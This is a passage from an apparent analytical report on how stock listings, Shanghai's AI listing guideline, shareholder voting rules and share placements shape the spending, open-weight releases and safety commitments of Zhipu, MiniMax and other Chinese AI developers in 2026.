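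Under Article 5 of the guideline, applicants show large-scale use with figures such as numbers of users or devices, recent model calls and download rankings in mainstream AI communities. Releasing open weights helps with the download rankings, because closed models cannot appear in them. But the guideline does not require open weights, and a firm with a closed model could rely on its user numbers and model calls instead.

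The download measure also gives labs little reason to publish their best model. A lab could release a small model that millions of people download and keep its flagship closed. Publishing the flagship might weaken other parts of the lab's application, because some model calls would go to other hosts. Article 9 requires a clear plan for making money from the models, which gives labs another reason to keep some of them closed. The criteria therefore favour having some popular open-weight models rather than openness in general.

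The case for launching early is clearer, because the Shanghai Stock Exchange's English announcement, *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set*, treats launch and large-scale use as "strong validation" that the business model works. A lab that has kept all its models in-house cannot qualify, however good they are. But one successful product is enough, so a lab that already has one can hold back its next model and still apply.

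Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shows how a single release could support claims about rankings, downloads and usage. Zhipu published the weights early on 17 June, hours before the exchange issued the guideline. According to Shanghai Securities News, the model ranked first among available models on Code Arena, where users compare coding models' work without knowing which model produced it. The timing is poor evidence that Zhipu was aiming at the criteria, since a launch takes much longer than a day to prepare. But the exchange had sought views from interested parties while drafting, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号》起草说明*, so firms may have known roughly what to expect.

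### How far the criteria reward safety

Article 4 lists robustness and safety (安全性, which can also mean security) among its measures of technical advance, together with model size and capability. A lab with an unusually safe model could use this to strengthen its application. But the article names no safety test, minimum score or outside evaluator, whereas capability rankings are public.

Most of the other safety provisions are minimum requirements. Applicants must obtain official approvals, complete the required assessments and filings, and follow the law on online content, personal data, national security and intellectual property. A lab has a strong reason to meet these requirements, because one failure could prevent the listing, but little reason to exceed them. Each place it gains in a ranking, however, makes its application look better.

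Suppose a lab finds, two months before applying to list, that its new model is good at helping people break into computer systems. If it delays the launch to fix this, it may lose a top ranking and the users it would bring, and nothing in the guideline explicitly rewards the delay. If it launches and the model causes a scandal, it could fail Article 5, which rules out firms with major technical problems after launch. The lab therefore has a reason to prevent a public failure before the listing, but much less reason to reduce dangers that would probably appear later or that nobody would trace back to its model.

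The prospectus rules have a similar gap. Article 11 requires firms to explain their risks fully and gives two examples, failed research and disappointing sales. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention harm a model might cause.

The exchange's reviewers could use Article 4 to ask every applicant for outside safety tests, which would make safety much more valuable to a lab hoping to list. Shanghai publishes reviewers' questions and applicants' replies, so an AI developer's file would show how often reviewers ask about safety compared with rankings and revenue.

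Shanghai Securities News's interviewees disagreed about how the guideline would affect research. Investment bankers argued that a profit requirement would have forced labs either to chase quick profits at the expense of frontier work or to give up on mainland investors. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, expected Zhipu's and MiniMax's mainland listings to make life harder for teams that put technology ahead of revenue. Both could be right, because the guideline lets a lab list while it is losing money, but the lab still needs a credible plan to earn some.

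These incentives come from a stock exchange that applies state policy, and they affect private labs before any public investor has bought a share. If DeepSeek released several open-weight models just before applying to list, the reason could be either shareholder pressure or the exchange's listing criteria. Comparing DeepSeek with Moonshot, which does not have to meet Shanghai's criteria to list in Hong Kong, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

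The guideline may also give private investors some influence. According to the drafting note, the exchange will treat backing from experienced institutional investors as an important factor in judging a lab's standing. A founder who wants a Shanghai listing therefore has a reason to keep such investors happy even if, like DeepSeek's outside backers, they have no votes.

### Who can overrule management

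Ordinary shareholders cannot easily take control of Alibaba's board. The Alibaba Partnership, a group made up mostly of senior managers, has the right to nominate a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on its nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting. Changing this arrangement takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting, so holders of just over 5% of those votes could block a change.

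Tencent gives each share one vote. Its largest shareholder, the Dutch-listed investment group Prosus, owns a little under a quarter of the company, and its co-founder and chief executive, Ma Huateng, owns less than a tenth. Prosus is probably the outside investor best placed to challenge the management of any of these firms. It has also been selling Tencent shares steadily since 2022 to fund its own share buybacks, which gives it a direct interest in Tencent's current price. Polk and Sapienza's theory predicts that managers cater more to the market when shareholders need to sell sooner, but this matters less if Tencent's managers mostly ignore Prosus.

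Baidu's founder, Robin Li, owns less than a fifth of the company but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore keep Baidu spending on AI even if most other shareholders object.

MiniMax also has weighted voting rights, which give its founders a larger share of the votes than of the equity. Hong Kong lets such companies give some shares up to ten votes each, but every share gets only one vote on a few matters, including changes to the company's constitution and the choice of auditors and independent directors. MiniMax's other shareholders could use these votes to choose a more critical independent director or auditor. They would find it much harder to remove Yan Junjie, the founder who runs the company, because the founders' extra votes count in electing executive directors.

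Zhipu's founders have less protection. They belong to a group that has agreed to vote together, which held 29.84% of the company in June 2026, with one vote per share, and included three of the nine directors. Other shareholders could outvote the group if enough of them voted the same way. Major changes need two-thirds of the votes cast, so the group could block one on its own unless almost 90% of all shares were voted.

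If protection from shareholders affects how firms behave, Zhipu should respond to investors more readily than MiniMax when both face similar news. The comparison is imperfect because the two firms sell different products and, by July, Zhipu was worth almost ten times as much as MiniMax.

### The state as a shareholder

State-linked investors own part of Zhipu. In 2025 it raised money from investment companies owned by several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Huxiu's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路* (2026) describes the 11 investors who bought large blocks in its IPO, together worth 5.76% of the company, as mainly state-backed funds. This may overstate the state's role, because the few it names include a private insurer, Taikang Life, and a hedge fund manager, WT Asset Management.

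Huxiu expected these holders to keep their shares because they care about industrial policy and long-term strategy. If so, they would put less pressure on Zhipu to raise its share price quickly than venture funds would, since venture funds must return money to their own investors. But they might press Zhipu for other things, such as using Chinese chips or winning more government customers.

The state can influence an AI firm with few or no shares. It can refuse permission for a public model service or a mainland share sale, whoever owns the company. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which is unlisted, and gained a seat on the subsidiary's board. If Zhipu followed official priorities, that would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of its listing.

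### What shareholders have voted on

At Zhipu's annual meeting on 22 June 2026, the board asked shareholders to approve the Shanghai listing and, in a separate resolution, the 15 billion yuan spending plan, most of it for new foundation models. Managers were seeking more money and offered shareholders no alternative plan.

The board also asked for permission to issue new shares worth up to 20% of the company, according to Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Atlas announces annual general meeting* (2026). Hong Kong companies routinely seek this "general mandate", which lets managers sell shares later without a vote on each sale. When Zhipu used a general mandate to sell shares in September, as Eastmoney's *智谱完成根据一般授权配售新H股* (2026) reported, shareholders who disliked the price or purpose could not vote the sale down.

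Zhipu held another meeting in November, solely to vote on its dealings with related parties, such as companies connected to its directors or large shareholders, over the first nine months of the year. Shareholders with an interest in those dealings could not vote. According to *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026), about 48% of the remaining shares took part. Of the almost 142 million shares voted, 99.99% were in favour and 3,502 were against.

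None of these items was a shareholder challenge to Zhipu's AI spending or releases. It is unclear whether investors at the other four firms have tried one, through a resolution, a board contest or a public campaign. At Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax, the voting rules make such a challenge so unlikely to succeed that an unhappy investor might not try. Large investors can also complain to managers in private, which outsiders would not see.

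Holders of US-traded shares can sue if they think a company misled them. In 2024, Alibaba agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle investors' claims that it had misled them about its treatment of merchants, though it denied wrongdoing. The threat of a similar case gives Alibaba and Baidu a reason to be careful in what they tell investors about AI, but the right to sue doesn't give shareholders a say over which models the companies release.

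Most dissatisfied investors simply sell. On 9 July 2026, when holders of 44.85% of MiniMax's shares became free to sell, the price fell almost 18%, and the founders could not use their extra votes to stop it. Zhipu's shares had risen 13% the day before, when the lock-up ended for only 5.76% of the company. Holders of about 40% of Zhipu, including Meituan, Ant, Tencent and Zhipu's own staff, are due to become free to sell on 8 January 2027.

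## Selling new shares to pay for computing power

Zhipu and MiniMax have to keep selling shares because both spend much more than they earn. MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of US$116.6 million for the first half of 2026 and an adjusted loss of US$293 million, more than twice the adjusted loss a year earlier. Listed firms often raise money through a placement, in which selected investors buy new shares, usually for less than the market price. When the share price falls, a firm has to sell a larger stake to buy the same computers.

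### From the IPOs to the lock-up dates

MiniMax told investors in early January that its IPO shares would cost HK$165 each (Bloomberg, *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top*, 2026). In March the shares touched HK$1,330, about eight times as much (金融界, *1个智谱≈8个Minimax，港股“AI大模型双雄”面临解禁大考！*, 2026). Shares in both MiniMax and Zhipu then roughly halved in the two weeks to 12 June as their lock-ups neared expiry (Caixin, *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near*, 2026). MiniMax's shares kept falling, but Zhipu's recovered at once. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, according to TMTPost, which means its shares had doubled in ten days.

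| Date in 2026 | Event | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | IPO price | 116.20 | 165 |
| March | MiniMax's peak | – | 1,330 |
| 29 May | Zhipu's high during the day; MiniMax's close | 1,993 | about 841 |
| 12 June | Close after two weeks of falls | 1,097 | 396 |
| 8 July | Zhipu's first lock-up ends | about 1,825 | about 363 |
| 9 July | MiniMax's first lock-up ends | about 2,032 | 297.40 |
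| 10 July | MiniMax announces its share and bond sale | 1,640 | 268.60 |

The prices marked "about" are worked back from reported percentage changes.

Trading in very few shares set these prices. TMTPost put the free float at under 3% for both companies before July. Zhipu's own figures imply a slightly higher float for the company. It sold 43.0 million shares in its IPO, and cornerstone investors, who commit to large blocks before an IPO, held 25.7 million of them under lock-up. That left about 17.4 million shares, or 3.9% of the company, for everyone else to trade, so a valuation of HK$1 trillion was based on the market price of that small portion.

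### Three days in July

Hong Kong generally bars a newly listed company from agreeing to issue more shares during its first six months of trading. For Zhipu and MiniMax, that ban ended within days of the first lock-ups, which had kept early investors from selling their shares.

Zhipu's shares rose 13% on 8 July, after most of its cornerstone investors had pledged to keep their holdings, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). Zhipu launched its placement the same day. It offered the shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, according to a term sheet described in The Standard (2026), and sold them at the bottom of that range, 13% below the market price. The shares still rose about another 11% on 9 July, after news of the placement was out.

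MiniMax's lock-up ended on 9 July, and its shares fell 18% that day. Between 2022 and 2025, Hong Kong technology shares fell by an average of 4% in the three months after a lock-up ended, according to TMTPost. More than 80% of MiniMax's pre-IPO and cornerstone investors had said they would keep their shares, 金融界 reported, so similar pledges probably do not explain why Zhipu did better. But MiniMax's free float grew much more, from a few per cent of the company to around half, while Zhipu's grew from about 4% to about 10%.

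Reports disagree on how much of MiniMax's stock the July lock-up expiry covered. TMTPost gave 44.85% of the company's shares, and 金融界 gave 48.9%, or 153 million shares. MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange’s Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* (2026), a filing from March, lists the founders and other executive directors, with 29% of the shares, as locked up until January 2027. It lists the games company miHoYo and the investment firm IDG, with 8%, as locked up until 8 July. It gives no total for the other early investors, so it implies only a ceiling of about 71%, which is consistent with both press figures.

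Before trading opened on 10 July, MiniMax announced that it was raising HK$16 billion. It would sell new shares at HK$268, about 10% below the previous close, and borrow the rest through a bond. The shares fell almost 10% that day to HK$268.60, just above the price of the new shares (Liu, 2026, *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day*). Zhipu's shares fell 19%, to slightly above their 7 July price.

Selling new shares at a discount lowers the value of existing ones, but only by about 1% at each company, based on closing prices on 9 July, so most of the fall must have had other causes. One may have been the number of shares on offer, since Zhipu and other technology companies were trying to raise up to HK$68 billion through Hong Kong placements that week, according to The Standard (2026).

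### The MiniMax founder's letter

Also on 10 July, Yan Junjie wrote to MiniMax's staff about the market's swings. He said he would take no pay until the company achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He also said he would give 4% of the company from his own shares, over the next four years, to staff who stayed and contributed. He would put another 1% into a fund for open-source communities. At that day's closing price, the two gifts were worth about HK$3.4 billion and HK$840 million.

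Giving up a salary is a small sacrifice for Yan, whose shares are worth HK$21 billion. Giving shares to staff is a real sacrifice, and it does not dilute other shareholders further because the shares are Yan's own. Any shares that staff had received near the March peak had lost about four-fifths of their value. The letter is fairly good evidence that a falling share price makes it harder to keep researchers, and that a founder will give up shares to offset this.

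It is much weaker evidence about openness. Yan may have hoped the fund would win goodwill among developers, but press accounts of the letter mention no promise to publish the weights of MiniMax's future models.

### What the lower price cost MiniMax's owners

MiniMax had 313.6 million shares before the placement. It sold 35.6 million new ones at HK$268 and raised HK$9.54 billion before costs, according to MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*. The sale increased the number of shares by 11.4%, reducing a 10% stake to 8.98%. At the March peak of HK$1,330, MiniMax would have needed to sell only 7.2 million new shares to raise the same amount. That would have increased the number of shares by 2.3% and reduced the 10% stake to 9.78%.

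The comparison measures how much the fall in the share price cost existing owners. It is not evidence that managers chose a bad time to sell, because the six-month ban still prevented MiniMax from selling new shares at the March price.

The other HK$6.5 billion came from an interest-free convertible bond, a loan that lenders can exchange for shares at a fixed price, here HK$335. If the lenders convert all of it, MiniMax will issue another 19.4 million shares, which would bring the total for July to 55.0 million, or 17.5% of the shares that existed before. At the March peak share price, raising HK$16 billion would have taken about 12 million new shares, or just under 4%.

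Full conversion would cut Yan's stake from 25.2% to 21.5%, but he would keep control because most of his shares carry ten votes each. His share of the votes would fall only from about 71% to 68%. A founder with one vote per share would have more reason to put off buying computers until the share price recovered.

The share price also limits how much MiniMax can raise without asking shareholders again. At the annual meeting in June, shareholders gave the board a general mandate to issue up to 62.7 million shares. Selling all of them would have raised about HK$83 billion at the March peak, but only about HK$17 billion at HK$268 a share. The July sales used up 88% of the mandate in five weeks.

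In August MiniMax's board asked shareholders for a new mandate. In a circular to them, *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), the directors wrote that waiting for the next annual meeting in June 2027 might cause the company to "miss favourable fund-raising windows". They added that they had no concrete plan to use the mandate. Yan could not vote in favour, so the other shareholders could reject this request.

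This is rare documentary evidence that managers plan around investor sentiment. But it concerns when to raise money, and a company can wait for a good time to sell shares without changing what it builds or releases.

### Zhipu's and Alibaba's sales

In a share placement after its IPO, Zhipu sold 19.78 million new shares for HK$31.4 billion, increasing its number of shares by 4.4%, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). It had sold more than twice as many shares in the IPO for about HK$5 billion. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that worked on Zhipu's listing, called the placement the world's first follow-on share sale by a standalone language-model company.

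Zhipu also sold more shares in the placement than the roughly 17.4 million that the public could trade before 8 July. The small float had helped push the price very high, and the company then sold a large block at close to that price. At the closing price on 12 June, less than four weeks earlier, Zhipu would have had to sell almost 29 million shares to raise the same sum, even without a discount.

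Zhipu needed the money partly because it had spent its IPO proceeds so quickly. It had used HK$2.06 billion by 29 May and HK$4.59 billion, or 94% of the total, by 30 June, so it spent more between those dates than it had from its listing to 29 May. Zhipu said its business was progressing faster than planned, according to the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) in *巨浪已来* (2026). The jump could reflect a large bill for computing power or a wish to show investors that the money was nearly gone before asking for more, but the figures don't show which.

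Zhipu took out loans to reserve computing power, then listed repaying them among the uses of the placement. Its plan for a Shanghai listing similarly lets it pay for projects first and reimburse itself from the share sale. A company that buys computing power this way commits itself to a later share sale, so it has more reason to care about its share price at the time of that sale.

Zhipu's plan to sell shares in Shanghai allows for a very wide range of prices. The company, listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, told investors in June that it wants to raise 15 billion yuan by issuing between 9.1 million and 38.8 million shares. If it issued the maximum, it could raise the full amount at about 390 yuan (roughly HK$450) a share, less than a quarter of its share price at the end of May. Only a severe fall in the share price would reduce the amount raised, although a smaller fall would still increase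 dilution. Zhipu also placed more shares in Hong Kong in September, before the Shanghai sale.

Alibaba's share placement in August was larger than Zhipu's and MiniMax's July sales combined. It raised HK$80 billion, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), about as much as Alibaba had spent on capex in the April–June quarter. Alibaba sold shares despite its shopping profits, which suggests that even a rich group can spend so much on AI that its share price affects how much the next data centre costs its shareholders.

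### Where the firms said the money would go

| Sale | Amount | Stated uses | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu placement, July 2026 | HK$31.4 billion | 55% research, including computing; 15% expansion, investments and acquisitions; 30% working capital, debts and general purposes | A research aim and a hiring priority, with no amount |
| MiniMax placement and bond, July 2026 | HK$16.0 billion | 80% AI infrastructure and model research; 10% developing and selling agent products; 10% working capital and general purposes | Not listed |
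| Alibaba placement, August 2026 | HK$80 billion | All on AI, mainly infrastructure | Not mentioned in 饶's account |
| Zhipu Shanghai listing, planned | 15 billion yuan | 80% foundation models; 13% model platform; 7% working capital | No separate heading |

MiniMax will spend its research money on new AI chips and fast networks to connect them, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026). The August circular also mentions more spending on "cloud security", which refers to protecting MiniMax's data and keeping its services running, not to testing whether a model is dangerous.

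Zhipu was the only one of the three to describe safety work in any detail. It named "rigorous safety governance" as one of four research aims, which would include studying how to constrain models and how to explain their decisions in terms of what individual neurons do. It also promised to hire more specialists in AI safety and alignment. Its founder, Tang Jie, discussed safety again in a letter to staff on 11 July.

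The other three aims would make safety work more necessary. Zhipu wants models that pursue projects for months or years, groups of thousands of agents that work without supervision, and systems that train other models and rewrite their own code inside secure test environments. The same 55% of the proceeds, about HK$17 billion, covers all four aims as well as computing power and recruitment, so Zhipu could spend a third of that money on safety, or almost none, and still use it as promised.

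Zhipu said the new safety staff would also strengthen its "corporate ESG management". ESG refers to the environmental, social and governance standards that some funds use to choose shares, which suggests the company expected some buyers to value a safety commitment. If so, the share sale gave Zhipu a reason to promise safety work, but not to spend a particular amount on it.

### Whether listing loosened budgets

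Stein's theory implies that a firm about to sell shares will care more about their current price. The July sales also fit a simpler explanation, that listing gave both start-ups far more money and let them spend it faster.

MiniMax's own calculations support this account. It spent US$252.8 million on research and development in 2025, or about US$21 million a month. In the circular, MiniMax estimated that the money from its July share sale would let it spend an additional US$92.6 million a month until the end of 2027. It used that estimate to justify raising its 2026 limit on purchases from Alibaba's cloud business from US$115 million to US$300 million, though it may not spend that much.

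MiniMax raised the July money to grow faster and could have survived without it for some time. It had US$1.0 billion in cash and other short-term assets at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and its IPO brought in roughly another US$675 million. Together these would cover almost three years of losses at the rate of early 2026.

The company originally expected to spend its IPO proceeds by the end of 2030. By 21 August 2026 it had spent about three-quarters of them, including everything set aside for model-research infrastructure. But it had spent only about a fifth of the money set aside for recruiting and training model researchers, so a shortage of cash probably did not limit its hiring.

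Alibaba, MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, owned 11.36% of the company in August and has a reason to welcome this spending. MiniMax bought US$75.6 million of cloud services from Alibaba in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in the whole of 2025. If MiniMax sells shares to the public and spends the money on Alibaba's servers, Alibaba's stake shrinks but its cloud revenue grows. Alibaba may therefore prefer higher spending to thrift.

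MiniMax also pressed ahead with its most expensive phase while its shares slid, according to Hsiao (2026) in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*. This is only weak evidence against catering theory, which predicts that a firm will cut investment when investors turn against it, because MiniMax's investors had not really done so. They ordered seven times as many securities as MiniMax was selling, according to 金融界, and the placement price was still 62% above the IPO price. Nobody yet knows what either start-up would do if buyers disappeared.

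Zhipu's and MiniMax's valuations may still have affected how much each could spend. Their 2025 revenues were fairly similar, yet Zhipu raised almost twice as much in July while diluting its shareholders well under half as much. If the price investors will pay for shares determines how much a start-up can spend, Zhipu should now be buying much more computing power than MiniMax. Such a gap could also arise between two private labs that investors valued differently, and DeepSeek's spending shows that a lab can find billions of yuan for infrastructure without a listing.

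MiniMax's bond gives it more money to spend now but may leave it with less in 2027. The bond falls due in July of that year, and if the shares are below HK$335 then, lenders will have little reason to convert it into shares. MiniMax would have to repay HK$6.5 billion in cash, which is about half of the money from the July sales that it plans to spend on infrastructure and research by the end of 2027. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to want the share price above HK$335 by that summer. Researchers studying whether MiniMax times its launches to raise the share price could look at the months before the bond falls due.

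## Open-weight releases, launch timing and the share price

Launching a model is one of the few things an AI firm can do within weeks to change what investors think of it. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 13 June 2026, less than four weeks before it sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares. Its share price rose 91% in the four trading days after the launch. If investors reward open-weight releases, a firm about to sell shares has a reason to publish a model's weights even if doing so loses it some customers.

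### What a lab gains and loses by publishing weights

An open-weight release lets developers who might never sign a contract with a Chinese start-up test a model, compare it with others and build products on it. In autumn 2026 the American coding tool Cursor added GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, which scored highest among open-weight models on Cursor's own coding test. 东方财富网's *智谱股价涨超5% GLM-5.3海外走红* (2026) linked the news to a rise of more than 5% in Zhipu's shares on 5 October. Cursor could also have bought access to a closed model, but open weights let an American company run the model on US servers instead of sending its customers' code to China.

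Zhipu told investors that openness would bring in paying customers. In its stock-exchange announcement of GLM-5.2, the company mentioned the open licence and said it expected the model to increase use of its platform and API, according to GMT8 Press' *ZhiPu (02513.HK) has launched its latest flagship model GLM-5.2* (2026).

Customers will pay for a model they could download free because running it themselves is expensive. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters (吕, 2026, *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*). At one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes, more than eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece can hold, so most customers would rather rent access. By March 2026, Zhipu's platform had reached annual recurring revenue (current subscription and usage revenue scaled up to a year) of 1.7 billion yuan, sixty times the level a year before, according to the technology site DoNews. Zhipu was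 publishing its main models' weights during that year.

An open release lets other companies rent out the same model. If a closed model would earn its developer 100 million yuan a year, and the developer would keep 40% of all paid use after an open release, total spending on the model would have to exceed 250 million yuan a year for the developer to earn more. In practice, usage would have to grow even more, because competing hosts push down the price.

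In the second half of 2026, Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed, while Zhipu promised to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. Alibaba's large cloud business should have made it more willing than Zhipu to publish weights, since a firm that rents out servers can still earn money from customers who run the model themselves. Zhipu may have promised its weights because it needed the attention more.

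TMTPost points out that open-weight developers generally earn about a tenth as much as closed ones, and puts annual revenue at roughly US$13 billion for OpenAI and US$45 billion for Anthropic. That gap is poor evidence of how much revenue firms lose by releasing open weights, because the American firms also had better models, more chips and richer customers.

Labs can reduce the loss by selling access before they release the weights. Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers four days before releasing its weights. It planned a two-week gap for GLM-5.3 and said it would use the time to assess the model's safety and strengthen its protections, according to 张 in *刚刚！智谱发布GLM-5.3模型、“为编程而生”，性能比肩Fable 5*. Two weeks without competing hosts is also worth money to Zhipu, so the delay alone does not show its motive.

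### The market reaction to GLM-5.2

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement came from a particular piece of news. For each day, the abnormal return is

AR = R − (α + βM)

where R is the share's return, M is the return on a market index, β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the index, and α is the share's usual daily gain when the index is flat. Researchers normally estimate α and β from several months of trading before the event.

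That method works badly for Zhipu. Its shares gained an average of 3.35% a day between its listing in January and 18 June, according to the data site PortfoliosLab. A standard estimate would treat a gain of about 3% a day as normal, although no share can rise that fast for long. A simpler version sets α to 0 and β to 1, so the abnormal return is the share's return minus the index's. The table uses the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks 30 large technology companies in Hong Kong.

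| Date in June 2026 | News | Zhipu's close (HK$) | Zhipu | Index | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (Friday) | – | 1,097 | – | – | – |
| 15 (Monday) | First trading since GLM-5.2's launch | 1,457 | +32.8% | +1.3% | +31.5 points |
| 16 | – | about 1,474 | +1.2% | −2.2% | +3.4 points |
| 17 | Weights published; Shanghai listing news | about 1,660 | +12.6% | +0.2% | +12.4 points |
| 18 | First full day after the Shanghai news | 2,094 | +26.1% | −1.4% | +27.5 points |

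Zhipu's prices come from Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026) and 财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). The two marked "about" are calculated from the later percentage changes. The index figures come from 东方财富网's *6月15日港股收盘* (2026) and Hong Kong Herald's *Hong Kong stocks close 1.4 pct lower* and *Hong Kong stocks close 1.59 pct lower*. The index change for 17 June is calculated from the index's levels on the days before and after.

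The four abnormal returns add up to about 75 percentage points. The choice of β hardly affects them because the index moved so little. With a β of 2.5, the figure for 15 June would be 29.6 points instead of 31.5. The index had included Zhipu since 8 June, so subtracting the index's return also removes a little of Zhipu's own rise.

The shares were so volatile that even a large daily move could be noise. A steady gain of 3.35% a day would have multiplied the price more than thirtyfold by 18 June, but it rose only about seventeenfold because large falls cancelled many of the gains. That shortfall implies that the standard deviation, a measure of the usual size of daily moves, was roughly 11 percentage points. The abnormal return on 15 June was almost three times that, so investors were very probably reacting to something. The abnormal return on 17 June, when Zhipu published the weights, was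 only slightly larger than one standard deviation.

PortfoliosLab's data also include bigger moves than any of these. The shares rose 42.7% on 20 February, more than a week after Zhipu launched GLM-5, and fell 22.8% on the next trading day. They also jumped about 20% during trading on 24 February, 10 March and 18 March, according to the Hong Kong data service etnet.

### What else moved the shares

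The timing of GLM-5.2's launch was unusually lucky. That weekend, the US government barred foreign citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended both models entirely to comply. Zhipu announced its launch after the suspension, according to 财新网's *智谱盘中一度涨近48% 新模型GLM-5.2已全量开放* (2026). Even without a launch, Zhipu would have gained some customers from the loss of access to a leading American coding model and from rising American prices, which Chang (2026) also mentions in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

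Zhipu's shares made their biggest jump on Monday, before the company had published the weights. It had promised on Saturday to release them the following week, according to DoNews' *智谱GLM-5.2今晚全量开放，下周开源并上线API* (2026). Monday's rise therefore combines the effects of the model's quality, the promise of open weights and Anthropic's withdrawal. The release on Wednesday gave investors little new information, because they had been expecting it for days.

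Zhipu also moved closer to selling shares in Shanghai on Wednesday. The mainland regulator's website showed that Zhipu's preparations for a listing had moved to the final check before an application, and the Shanghai exchange issued Guideline No. 10, its new listing criteria for AI developers. The 26% rise on Thursday could be a delayed response to the model, a response to the Shanghai news, or both.

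Before July, the public could trade only 17.4 million Zhipu shares, which magnified price moves, whatever their cause. Mainland investors gained access to the shares on 8 June through Stock Connect, a trading link between the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges. Their net purchases exceeded HK$5 billion in about two weeks, according to 凤凰网's *港股AI双雄遭空头伏击，7月迎超千亿港元解禁潮* (2026). At HK$1,600 a share, that is about 3.1 million shares, or 18% of those the public could trade. Purchases on that scale could raise the price sharply even if nobody's view of GLM-5.2 changed.

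MiniMax's shares also rose, which gives a rough idea of how much of Zhipu's rise was specific to Zhipu. On 22 June, short sellers, who bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares, sold 239,700 MiniMax shares for HK$141 million, according to 凤凰网. That is about HK$588 a share, 48% above MiniMax's close on 12 June. Zhipu rose 120% over the same five trading days. MiniMax had launched its M3 model two weeks earlier to a poor reception, so its shares probably rose because investors were buying Chinese AI developers in general.

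The bank JPMorgan raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2030 by 7% to 16% after the launch, according to Chang and Feng in the South China Morning Post. If a company's value rises roughly in line with its expected revenue, the model explains only a small part of the rise in Zhipu's share price, which more than doubled, although other investors may have been more optimistic than JPMorgan.

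Zhipu's shares later lost this gain and closed at HK$426.20 on 6 November, according to etnet's *Stock Quote* (2026), 61% below their price just before the launch. The temporary rise was still useful to Zhipu, because it had sold new shares in a July placement at almost four times the November price.

### Releases by the five listed firms

| Firm | Model | Date | Weights | First trading day's move |
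|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | 29 January 2025 | Closed | – |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 (plan to publish weights) | 14 February 2025 | Open from 30 June | about −7% |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B | 6 March 2025 | Open | +8.4% |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-T1 | 21 March 2025 | Closed | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | Open | – |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B | 27 June 2025 | Open | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | Open | Not yet listed |
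| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | Closed | about +9% |
| MiniMax | M2 | 27 October 2025 | Open | Not yet listed |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 | 13 November 2025 | Closed | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | Open | +29% |
| MiniMax | M3 | 1 June 2026 | – | more than −15% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | Open from 17 June | +32.8% |
| MiniMax | H3 (video) | 31 July 2026 | Open | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Open, after a delay | – |
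| Tencent | Hy4 | 4 November 2026 | Open from 20 November | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | – |
| MiniMax | M4 | 3 December 2026 | Not yet published | +34% by late morning |

The GLM-5 figure comes from *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026). Dashes mark missing information. Journalists tend to report dramatic share-price moves after a launch more than small ones, so most of the missing moves were probably small. Averaging the reported moves would greatly exaggerate the usual reaction.

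Investors have not obviously rewarded Alibaba for releasing open weights. Its shares rose about as much after it launched the closed Qwen3-Max as after it released the open-weight QwQ-32B. However, Alibaba also promised to spend more on AI the day it launched Qwen3-Max, which may have pleased investors more than the model did.

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, as it had Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, although it had published the weights of Qwen3 and many smaller models. It has often used open models to attract developers while charging for its most capable one.

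Baidu's shares fell on 17 February 2025, the first trading day after it announced that it would switch to open weights, but the announcement was probably not the cause. China's leader, Xi Jinping, met prominent technology founders that day. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, did not appear to be among them, and the financial press mostly attributed the fall to his apparent absence.

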